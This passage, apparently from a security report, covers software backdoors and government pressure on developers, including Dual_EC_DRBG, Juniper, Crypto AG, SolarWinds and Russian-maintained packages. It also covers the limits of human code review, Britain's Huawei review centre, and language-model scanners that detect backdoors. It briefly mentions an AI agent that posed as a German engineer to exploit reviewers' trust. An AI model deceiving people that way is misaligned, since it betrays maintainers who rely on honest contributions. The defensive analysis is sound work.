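The clearest example from an open-source project is Shadowsocks, a program people in China use to get around internet censorship. In August 2015 its Chinese author, known as clowwindy, wrote that the police had told him to stop working on it and then to delete the code from GitHub. He said he had no choice but to obey. Other people had copies, and developers elsewhere continued the project. As far as anyone knows, the police did not ask for a backdoor, only for the program's removal, which everyone could see immediately.

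Large companies also give in to government pressure. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. News outlets reported at the time that officials had threatened to prosecute named employees in Russia, and the *Washington Post* later reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow. The Russian authorities said the app illegally interfered in an election.

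The American examples mostly involve contracts. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US communications-interception agency, withheld work from the company after he refused to join a surveillance programme in 2001. He made this unproven claim while defending himself against insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him. A better documented case of the NSA's dealings with a supplier involves a random-number generator.

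### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on numbers that attackers cannot guess. A program usually gets them from a random-number generator, which starts with a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the rest of the series, including the keys that will protect later messages. The NSA supplied the design for Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006.

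The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding one to another. Adding Q to itself *s* times gives a point called *s*Q. A computer does this quickly even when *s* has more than 70 digits, but there was no practical way to work back from Q and *s*Q to *s*. In each round, the generator takes its secret state *s* and does two things:

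1. It calculates *s*Q and releases most of the result as the "random" output.
2. It calculates *s*P and keeps the result as its next secret state.

Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number *d*, set P = *d*Q, and kept *d*. That person can multiply the output *s*Q by *d* to get *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which is the next secret state.

The calculation is easier to follow with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and *d* be 7, so that P is 35. If the state is 3, the output is 3 × 5 = 15 and the next state is 3 × 35 = 105. An outsider sees only the 15, but someone who knows *d* can multiply it by 7 to get the next state, 105. Anyone could find *d* in this example by dividing 35 by 5, but the equivalent division on the curve was infeasible, so outsiders could not work out *d*.

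The real generator releases only one of the point's two coordinates and drops 16 of that coordinate's 256 bits. An attacker must therefore try up to 65,536 values for the missing bits and check each against later output, which takes a computer little time.

The standard listed P and Q without showing how the NSA had chosen them. Designers can avoid suspicion by generating such points with a public procedure that prevents anyone from knowing *d*. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products that needed US government certification had to use the listed ones.

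Working only from the published standard, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. The generator was slow, and researchers had already found that its output was not quite random, so many specialists assumed nobody would use it.

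In September 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption and influencing standards. The *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos suggested the agency had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a NIST standard. NIST said that it would never deliberately weaken a standard, advised people to stop using the generator, and later removed it.

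The security company RSA had made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a closed-source library that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the contract, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million for a deal that set this default. RSA categorically denied any secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed. It said that it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA was a trusted partner in strengthening encryption, that customers could select others, and that it had relied on NIST after the 2007 warning. The statement didn't address the reported payment.

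Michael Wertheimer, a former research director of the NSA, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor. He called the failure to do so regrettable, but did not say that the NSA knew *d*. Nobody has published *d* for the standard's points. The design provably allowed a backdoor, and the documents make it very likely that the NSA intended one, but there is no public evidence that the agency used it.

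Anyone with the right mathematics could have read the source code and seen the whole mechanism, including both points, but not who knew *d*. A programmer comparing the code with the standard would have found that they matched perfectly and might have been reassured. In OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, a bug stopped the generator from working in the government-certified version, and the developers learned of this only in late 2013. Apparently nobody had been using it, or had read or tested that code carefully enough to notice.

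### A different key in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG from 2008 in ScreenOS, the closed-source system that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Juniper replaced the standard's constant Q with one of its own. It said a second generator processed the output, so outsiders would not see the raw numbers an attack requires.

In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the history in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) by comparing versions of the installed program. A programming error had caused ScreenOS to skip the second generator, which exposed the raw output after all. In 2012, somebody replaced Juniper's Q with another value. Whoever knew the matching *d* could decrypt private connections through the firewalls. Separate unauthorized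 code added a master password that let anyone who knew it log in as administrator.

Someone with the source code could have found the skipped generator by following the program step by step, and the master password by asking why the login code compared its input with that text. The new Q was harder to spot because it looked as random as the old one. Only the change history would have given a reader reason to ask why someone had altered a fixed value and who had approved it. Customers had neither the source code nor the history, and more than three years passed before Juniper noticed.

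Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted the generator at the request of the Pentagon, a major customer, and that investigators tied the 2012 change to a Chinese hacking group. Outsiders can't confirm either account from public evidence, and the Chinese government denies sponsoring hacking. If both accounts are right, Juniper introduced a weakness to satisfy the US government, without a legal order, and that weakness later helped the Chinese government.

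### Secret owners and uninvited intruders

A government that owns a developer can have its products altered without issuing a legal order. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA, the US foreign intelligence service, and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

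The owners had the machines designed to let them read the messages, while the output still passed the usual statistical tests. Most employees didn't know. Some engineers became suspicious, and managers put them off with excuses. The CIA and BND declined to comment on the report but did not dispute the documents. The company that bought Crypto AG's international business said it had no link to either agency and was shocked by the news. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993.

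Customers never received complete, trustworthy designs. If they had, good cryptographers could probably have found many of the weaknesses. They would still have had trouble proving intent, because the designers wanted any weakness that was discovered to look like a mistake. Researching the company's ownership would not have helped much either, since the company was Swiss, private and officially neutral. This is the only case here in which documents show that governments controlled the developer and deliberately weakened its products for decades.

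The attackers who tampered with Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds, did so without anyone's consent. Their tool watched for the start of an Orion build, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, let the build finish, and put the original file back. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed them between March 2020 and that December, when the attack was discovered. The attackers exploited their access further at only a small fraction of these customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House.

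The US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it. The harmful file was never in the repository, so source review would have missed it. SolarWinds was under American jurisdiction, so a buyer who worried only about Russian developers would have considered it safe.

### easyjson and maintainers in Russia

None of these cases involves a government using a legal order to make the maintainers of an open project insert a backdoor. In 2010, however, a former government contractor told Theo de Raadt, who leads the open-source operating system OpenBSD, that the FBI had paid developers to plant backdoors in OpenBSD's encryption code about ten years earlier. De Raadt published the message so that anyone could check the claim. Developers examined the code and found bugs but no backdoor, and one of the people accused denied the story. De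 Raadt later said that a company had probably received a contract to write backdoors but that he did not believe any had reached OpenBSD.

In 2025, a dispute began over the Russian maintainers of easyjson, a small package that programs in the Go language use to read and write JSON, a common text format for data. ecosyste.ms' *github.com/mailru/easyjson* lists 24,727 packages that depend on it. The American company Hunted Labs reported that developers in Moscow who work for VK, a large Russian internet company, appeared to control easyjson completely. According to the report, quoted in the forum thread *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without*, Russian state-owned entities control VK, and one of VK's leaders is under US and EU sanctions.

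Red Cell Partners' *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code* reports that Russian contributors made more than 85 percent of the changes, but also that the code has no confirmed vulnerabilities. Red Cell has invested in Hunted Labs, which sells a tool for detecting foreign influence in software, so both companies benefit from the alarm, though that doesn't make their facts wrong. But VK's role was never secret, since the project is hosted on GitHub under the company's own name.

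Participants in the forum thread objected that the report did not specify how Russia could legally demand a backdoor. The duty to assist the FSB is a plausible route, since it applies to organizations in general. But concluding that the package is dangerous requires evidence that somebody has used this legal power, and no one has produced any.

Anchore, another company that sells security tools, argues in *easyjson and foreign influence* that the right amount of panic is "not much". It points out that popular projects often list no location, that people can easily give a false one, and that a spy would be unlikely to choose to work under a Russian company's name. This is a fair point about spies who join a project on purpose, as the person behind Jia Tan may have done. It applies less to coercion, because the police can easily find an honest developer who gives his real name and employer.

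Counting contributors by country can mislead, as the package's record shows. The latest change listed in the change log on Chromium's *easyjson* page is by Nicolas S. Dade, whom a participant in the forum thread identifies as American. But Vasily Romanov merged several earlier changes from other contributors. The country of the people who can accept changes and publish releases matters most, because a project could have mostly foreign contributors and still depend on one person whom a government can pressure.

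Two years before the Hunted Labs report, a user asked the maintainers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, to drop easyjson because of sanctions on its owners. Kubernetes' *Use of a third party library maintained by a Sanctioned Entity* records the request, and the maintainers kept the library. They already pinned every dependency, stored a copy of its source code in their own repository, built from that copy, and reviewed the differences before accepting an update. A harmful new release of easyjson would have had to pass that review. One participant thought easyjson looked abandoned, but pkg.go.dev's *easyjson* (2026) shows a release on 14 March 2026.

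A similar argument followed in August 2025 over fast-glob, a JavaScript package for finding files. Its only maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, lives near Moscow and works for Yandex, a big Russian technology company. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reports about 70 million downloads a week and at least 30 uses in US Defense Department software packages. Hunted Labs warned that he might be vulnerable to coercion by the FSB. It found no malicious code and no ties between him and any attacker, and published its report without speaking to him first, according to Slashdot's *Defense Department Reportedly Relies On Utility Written by Russian Dev*.

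Malinochkin answered that he had started the project before he joined Yandex, that it was not part of his job, and that nobody had ever asked him to manipulate it or add hidden changes. Outsiders can't verify this, and someone under a secrecy order might have to say the same thing. But nothing he does could disprove the accusation either, because it is about what a government might do to him in future. Outsiders can, however, check the code in each release.

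Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, asked the US national cyber director to track open-source contributions from developers in adversary nations, citing XZ Utils, fast-glob and China's security laws. Of these examples, only XZ Utils had a backdoor. The nationality of whoever planted it is unknown, and a register of developers' declared locations would probably have missed them.

A company's address may not show who supplies its code. Pawlowska (2026), in *European Password Manager Shares Origins and Updates with State-Certified Russian Firm*, investigated Passwork, a Spanish company whose password manager is popular with European public bodies and universities. She found technological ties to a Russian counterpart, which experts described to her as a state-level security risk. Somebody could use shared updates to tamper with a product, but the sharing doesn't establish that anyone has.

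### Maintainers in several countries

Hunted Labs suggested that Malinochkin add more maintainers, and readers on Slashdot replied that an unpaid volunteer has no obligation to do that for the Pentagon. Whether more maintainers help depends on the project's rules. If any one of five maintainers can publish a release alone, a government needs to pressure only one of them, and recruiting them from five countries gives five governments a maintainer to pressure. If every release needs approval from two people in different countries, a government that controls one approver still has to persuade, deceive or impersonate the other.

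How much protection approvals give depends on how carefully the reviewers read the code. Two honest reviewers in different countries could both have accepted Dual_EC_DRBG because it matched an official standard. Having reviewers of different nationalities also gives less protection if they have the same employer, or if their governments work together, as the American and West German intelligence services did at Crypto AG.

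Users of a public project, unlike those of a closed product, can also protect themselves by taking the code and continuing without the original maintainers, as they did with Shadowsocks. This works only after somebody notices the problem, so it helps the insurance firm to know who can accept a change to a package like easyjson, who can publish a release alone, where those people live and who pays them. A project's public pages usually show some of this, but rarely where volunteers' parents live or whether an official has contacted them.

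## Reading the source code: skills, time and results

The insurance firm may know who could alter its gateway, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether anyone has. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that promotes secure software, considers security review of code probably the most effective way to find security bugs early in development, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). A customer's reviewer usually gets a finished program and can't question the people who wrote it, as developers can when they review each other's changes.

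### How a reviewer works

Manuals such as OWASP's *Code Review Guide* (2013) help reviewers find their way through unfamiliar code. The reviewer first sets the scope by identifying the exact version, the features the firm will switch on, the dependencies, and what an attacker would most want. In the gateway, an attacker would most want the passwords for the model providers and the text of the claims. The reviewer should also list any code that nobody will read, so that the firm doesn't later assume it passed review.

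Next, the reviewer lists every place where outside data enters the program. The gateway takes in requests from the firm's applications, answers from the models, settings from a file and logins from administrators. The reviewer traces each input through the code to any sensitive operation it can reach, such as running a command, opening a file or checking a password. In the D-Link router, tracing the text a browser sends to identify itself would have led to the backdoor. It also helps to work backwards from the password check, looking for ways around it.

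Some kinds of code deserve a closer look wherever they appear, such as comparisons with unexplained fixed values, long stretches of scrambled text, commands that the program assembles while it runs, and network addresses unrelated to its purpose. Legitimate programs contain them too, so the reviewer has to find out why each one is there.

A reviewer who read only the main program would miss an attack like the one on XZ Utils, which used a build script and compressed files disguised as test data. So the reviewer also reads any code that runs during building and installation, and checks what each test file is for. Python can also run code from certain configuration files every time it starts, even if no one has opened the program they came with.

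The reviewer reads the change history last, or first if time is short, looking for recent changes to logins, encryption, network connections and the build. For each one, the reviewer checks whether the description matches the change and notes who wrote it and who approved it. At Juniper, this step was the most likely to reveal the swapped constant.

Reviewers often run the program as well as read it. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner looked for flaws in nine versions of the same web application by reading the source and by attacking the running program with an automated tool. Programs and AI models can also search the source, and can cover far more of it than a person can.

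### The skills it takes

Few people can do all of this well. The table shows what each part of the work requires and how easily an ordinary company could hire for it. The last column is a rough judgement, and it will vary by country and budget.

| Work | Skills | Can an ordinary customer hire them? |
|---|---|---|
| Following data through the gateway | Python, web applications, common attacks | Yes, from most security consultancies |
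| Working out what the program can reach on the server | Linux, containers, access rights | Yes, and the firm's own administrators may have them |
| Reading the change history | Programming, patience, some knowledge of the project | Yes, for a limited period of the history |
| Reading build and installation scripts | Build tools, command-line scripts, release systems | Sometimes; many programmers rarely touch these files |
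| Checking encryption | Cryptography, including the mathematics | From specialist firms, usually for a few days |
| Reading the software that runs the open-weight model | C++, graphics-chip programming, machine-learning libraries, model file formats | Rarely; few people combine these with security experience |

The firm will need a cryptographer less if it chooses software that leaves encryption to a well-known library, although well-known libraries have included Dual_EC_DRBG too. The firm can't easily avoid the machine-learning software. Some model file formats allow a file to run code when a program opens it, so a reviewer has to know the format as well as the program.

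### How long it takes

The best-known measurements of reading speed come from SmartBear's 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers caught fewer defects when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour, and SmartBear, which sells review software, advised them to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The study covered ordinary defects in code written by the reviewers' colleagues. A stranger looking for something deliberately hidden would probably need to read more slowly, so 400 lines an hour is a generous assumption.

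The amount of code is harder to estimate because it depends on which features and dependencies the firm installs. PyTorch, a library that many programs use to run open-weight models, has well over a million lines alone. One million is therefore a low figure for all the programs the firm needs, even without the operating system. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025, though much of that code supports hardware that a given machine doesn't have. The table uses an assumed fee of $150 an hour and, for the update, an assumed 5,000 changed lines.

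| What someone reads | Lines | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change | 160 | 0.4 | $60 |
| One update of the gateway | 5,000 | 12.5 | $1,875 |
| The firm's AI software, low estimate | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | $375,000 |
| The Linux kernel | 40,000,000 | 100,000 | $15 million |

Nobody reads carefully for eight hours a day. At four hours a day and 220 days a year, one person would need almost three years to read the million lines, and by then the developers would have replaced much of that code. This estimate assumes a single reader, but researchers have warned that manual review can be impractical because it may take several people to find one flaw.

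The firm can count the lines in its own software in a few minutes with a free tool and use that figure in the same calculation. It can then concentrate on the code that handles passwords and outside data, which may be a few percent of the total, and switch off features it doesn't need.

### Reading only what changed

After the first review, the firm need only read the lines that changed, which a program can list by comparing the two versions. Reviewing an update with 5,000 changed lines takes 12.5 hours instead of 2,500. Reviewing weekly updates of that size would still take 650 hours and cost almost $100,000 a year. The firm could update less often, but it would then wait longer for fixes for known flaws.

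Some updates are far larger, as the changes in a commit or a new release can run from thousands to millions of lines (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*). The firm also has to read the updates to the dependencies. Kubernetes does this for its copies of other projects' code, but it has many more developers than an insurance firm can spare.

Reading only the changes also assumes that the first version was clean, because a backdoor that was already there will not show up among the differences. And a change can be dangerous because of lines it leaves alone. For example, a new page might retrieve a customer's records through an old function that never checks who is requesting them. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on security review of pull requests, allows for flaws that a reviewer can find only by reading unchanged code elsewhere in the repository.

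### What reviewers miss

Even careful reviewers don't reliably find the vulnerabilities in source code. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A customer therefore can't identify the best reviewer by years of experience or the length of the report.

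Later experiments looked at why reviewers miss flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years' professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 of the 146, the code had a textbook flaw called SQL injection. It pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type in a command of their own. Of these 80 reviewers, 52 (65 percent) found the flaw.

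The other 66 participants reviewed code that did not reject negative amounts, which users could exploit. Only 14 of them (21 percent) noticed, although both flaws came from trusting the user's input. The researchers then told everyone who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. On a second reading, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the missing check. A well-made backdoor is likely to resemble the missing check more than the SQL injection, because its designer will avoid flaws that reviewers know from textbooks.

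Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether asking people to look for security problems helps them find any. The 160 lines of code in the test wrote users' passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that has been unsafe for years. Of 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the log problem and seven found the MD5 problem. Of 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the log problem and 25 found the MD5 problem. The one person who noticed the log problem without prompting worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

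Some participants also got a checklist, with either 22 questions or seven that fitted the code. Neither checklist improved the results significantly. Telling a reviewer to look for security problems costs the firm nothing, and the firm should put this instruction in the contract. But even with that instruction, more than half the participants missed that the code wrote passwords to a log file, though the code would fit on a few pages.

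These reviewers were volunteers reading a stranger's code for a $5 charity donation, so paid specialists may well do better. Two security engineers who tried out the 2022 exercise found both flaws. On the other hand, nobody had tried to hide the flaws, and deliberately hidden ones may be harder to find.

More recent studies look at how reviewers react to AI-written code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible repairs. After participants had chosen one, the researchers told them that a person had written one repair and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the repair labelled as human-written, and a few said the label was why.

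*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to measure how people read code labelled as AI-written. People spent longer reading code with that label but did not scrutinize it more closely. Neither study measured how well people find backdoors, but they suggest a risk in the last step of the review procedure, looking up who made a change, because a trusted name can make a reader less careful. Both Jia Tan and the agent that posed as a German engineer exploited that kind of trust.

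### Changes designed to fool a reviewer

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's reviewers without asking them. They used false names to submit a handful of small repairs, some of which would have introduced a flaw. Their method relied on finding code that a small change could make vulnerable. For example, a program might keep the address of a piece of memory that it never releases, which only wastes a little space. A two-line repair that releases the memory looks correct, but if another part of the program still uses the old address, an attacker may be able to put their own data there. A reviewer who reads only the repair won't see the danger, because it lies in code that the repair doesn't touch.

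Wu and Lu concluded that it was practical for an attacker to introduce such flaws. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated and disagreed about what the test had shown, finding that kernel developers had rejected or ignored every faulty submission. The experiment had too few submissions to calculate a meaningful success rate.

The board also had 435 earlier contributions from the university rechecked, nearly all of them apparently made in good faith. It found mistakes in 64, of which 25 had since been corrected and 39 still needed repair. About one in seven had therefore passed review with a mistake, which may be stronger evidence of the limits of review than the experiment itself.

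The university's ethics board decided that the work did not count as research on human subjects. The maintainers, who had spent unpaid hours on deliberately bad code, disagreed. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor repairs, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the whole university. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper. Good figures on how often real maintainers accept disguised backdoors will remain hard to get, because few people are likely to repeat the test without permission, and reviewers who have given permission will expect it.

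The code a reviewer sees can also differ from the code the computer reads. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that switch the direction of text, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. *Trojan Source* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, showed that these characters can rearrange a line of code on the screen. A reviewer might see a line that lets only administrators continue, followed by a harmless comment. The computer reads the check as part of the comment, so it ignores the check and lets everyone continue. The paper also showed that a letter from another alphabet can make two different function names look identical.

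This trick is easy to counter once people know about it, because a simple search finds the characters. GitHub now warns about files that contain them, and Microsoft's code editor VS Code highlights them. The Rust compiler, which turns Rust source code into a program, rejects such code by default, and the GCC compiler for C can warn about it. The developers of Go left the problem to editors and review tools. Someone reading the code in an old editor or on a printout may still see nothing wrong.

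Attackers have since used other invisible characters. In October 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called GlassWorm, a set of malicious editor extensions whose harmful code looked like blank space. A careful reader could still have found the small piece of visible code needed to turn the blanks back into instructions.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The most thorough review with published results is probably the one Britain arranged for Huawei's network equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's communications-intelligence agency, decided which products mattered. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.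 Outside auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

Reviewers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had Huawei's source code, its equipment and copies of British operators' networks on which to test that equipment. The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). That year it completed 42 product evaluations, about one per employee, and examined four larger installations. Even at that rate, the staff could not have analysed the equipment without tools to scan all of it, and the board expected trouble finding new specialists.

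The reviewers first tried to show that the source code matched the installed software in 2011. They failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016, and the full code for British products appears to have started arriving in 2017.

The next obstacle was confirming that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it could not be confident of this. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same source. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds to their source, but each match required a special project and was not a routine result of Huawei's process. The board also pointed out that a match does not show whether the code is any good.

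The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. One release of the software for a mobile-phone base station contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Source code can mislead the people who read it. Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether the data will fit. In some places, programmers had kept a safe function's name but redefined it to call an unsafe one, so anyone reading the main code would have seen the safe function's name. The Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

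The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects it had identified and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. It warned that many different attackers could exploit them. Nobody at the centre publicly reported a backdoor, which is evidence in Huawei's favour because skilled people with privileged access had looked for years. But one of the several hundred apparent mistakes could still have been a deliberate backdoor.

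The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* praised Huawei for fixing specific problems but found no overall improvement in quality during 2020. The board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei in the long term. By the time of the report, the government had ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which forced Huawei to change its components. The NCSC feared that it would no longer be able to give enough assurance about some products.

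### Review centres run by Kaspersky and Microsoft

Some companies let outsiders read their closed source code. Kaspersky opened its first Transparency Center in Zurich in 2018, after the US government told its agencies to remove the company's antivirus software. Business customers and regulators can apply to read the source code and examine updates. They can also have the software rebuilt from source and compare it with the published version, which Huawei's reviewers struggled to do for years. Microsoft has shown source code to governments since 2003 under its Government Security Program and runs centres for them in several countries, but a private company such as an insurer couldn't use these.

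The main difference from the Huawei centre is time. A visiting team has days or perhaps weeks, in a room the company controls, to examine products with millions of lines of code. HCSEC had a permanent staff that built its own tools and reviewed the same products year after year. Assessments of its findings were also made public, while neither Kaspersky nor Microsoft publishes a comparable record of what visitors have found.

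Visitors can still check something narrow, such as how a particular feature handles customers' files, but they can't check what the next update will contain, and antivirus software updates itself many times a day. Kaspersky offered the US government independent checks of its products and updates, but the Commerce Department decided these would not remove the risk and went ahead with its ban in 2024.

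### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

Anybody can read open-source code at any time, without going to a visitors' room. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, call the idea a guiding principle of open-source development.

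The evidence on whether code review improves security is mixed. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) presents evidence that review improves both quality and security, and a related study of more than 3,000 open-source projects concluded that it reduces security bugs. Other work had linked more reviewers to better security, but Meneely and colleagues' results from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicted this. One possible reason is that developers ask more people to review code they already consider risky.

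Most reviewers are also looking for things other than security flaws. Only about 1 percent of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws, according to research that Braz and colleagues cite. Paul (2023), in *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects*, notes that Chromium, Mozilla and Qt all require review and still report many vulnerabilities after release.

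Popular code can also have few readers. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers, was in OpenSSL for two years before researchers found it in 2014. A large share of the world's secure websites used the library, and each operator could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked it, but only a few people maintained it.

Raymond's fuller version of the claim was that with enough testers and developers, somebody would quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody would see the solution. That works well when users notice that a program crashes or gives wrong answers, but a good backdoor does nothing noticeable until someone uses the trigger. The XZ backdoor fits his description only because it slowed down logins and Andres Freund was free to read the source code. With a closed product, he might have had to complain to the manufacturer.

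Openness has helped in other cases too. In March 2021 attackers broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and added a backdoor. Developers spotted it before an official release. The student who read the agent's pull request to myNetwork did the same for a much smaller project. In both cases the change was new and public, and someone happened to read it.

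Publishing the source also didn't protect people who downloaded vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, from its official site in 2011. Attackers had replaced the release with one that gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a smiley face as a username. Kokkonis and colleagues write that the site distributed the altered release for several days. Anyone who opened the altered file could easily spot the smiley, but someone who read only the developer's own copy of the code would not have seen it.

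## Programs and AI models that search code for backdoors

One person would need almost three years to read the million lines in the insurance firm's AI software. GuardDog, a free scanner, takes about 2.5 seconds to scan a package of 3,000 lines, and at that speed would scan a million lines in about a quarter of an hour. Telling harmful code from legitimate code is much harder, because both can do the same thing. For example, a backup program and a program that steals data both read files and send them over the network.

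### Three ways to search

The simplest method is to match known patterns. A scanner has a list of rules, such as "this package runs a command during installation", and reports every file that fits one. Better scanners also follow data through the program, so they report code that reads a password file only if the contents are then sent off the machine. Rules find copies and close variants of known attacks, but no rule would have caught the swapped constant in Juniper's firewalls.

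A second method, fuzzing, runs the program on a huge number of generated inputs. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs and changes them at random. If a changed input makes the program run a part of its code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. Developers mostly use fuzzing to find crashes, but a backdoor rarely causes one, so a fuzzer that searches for backdoors has to detect some other sign.

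The third method is to have a language model read the code and judge what it is for. A model can recognise a harmful purpose that no rule describes, but it can also misread the code.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table shows five of the tools.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
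|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Matches patterns in the text | 92% | 79% |
| GuardDog | Matches patterns and follows data | 90% | 2.5% |
| Packj, tracing mode | Runs the package | 95% | 64% |
| SocketAI | Language model judges the code alone | 44% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares the code with known malware | 94% | 1.5% |

OSSGadget flags so many harmless packages partly because it reacts to the names of download commands even in comments and user instructions. SocketAI and IntelGuard ran the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the 49-percentage-point difference in their detection rates comes from how each tool used it. SocketAI's procedure instructs the model to challenge its own suspicions, and the model then dropped many correct ones. IntelGuard first gives the model similar examples from a collection of known attacks.

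These scores probably overstate how well the tools would work for the firm. The experts who decided which packages were malicious used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find the suspicious lines, which may have raised both tools' scores. In 80 percent of the malicious packages, the attackers made no attempt to hide what the code did. PyPI (2026) explains that most malware on its registry arrives as new packages, whereas the attackers behind the harmful LiteLLM releases inserted code into a package that people already used. A scanner that is good at finding crude malware in new packages may miss a backdoor in an update to an established program.

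### Lily

Kokkonis and colleagues designed Lily for updates to established programs. It relies on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it wants to open a file, start another program or use the network. A backdoor has to make such requests to achieve much. Lily compares two versions of a program in three steps:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from tests of earlier versions, and records which types of system call each input causes. These combinations stand for the program's normal behaviour.
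2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input causes a combination that is not on the normal list, Lily runs the same input on the old version.
3. If the old version produces the same combination, Lily ignores it. Otherwise it raises an alarm and points to the changed lines that the input reached or that led to the system calls.

When testing the altered release of vsFTPd, the fuzzer eventually tries a username containing the smiley face. The program then opens a network connection and starts a command line. None of the saved inputs causes this combination, and the old version does not produce it either. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report lists seven lines in one file, enough for a programmer to recognise the backdoor.

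Lily reports behaviour only if it is both new and unusual, because either test alone raises too many false alarms. Safe releases often add features, and a program may do rare but harmless things when it reads a damaged file. Lily raised false alarms in 20 percent of its runs on safe releases when it reported everything unusual, and in 58 percent when it reported everything new.

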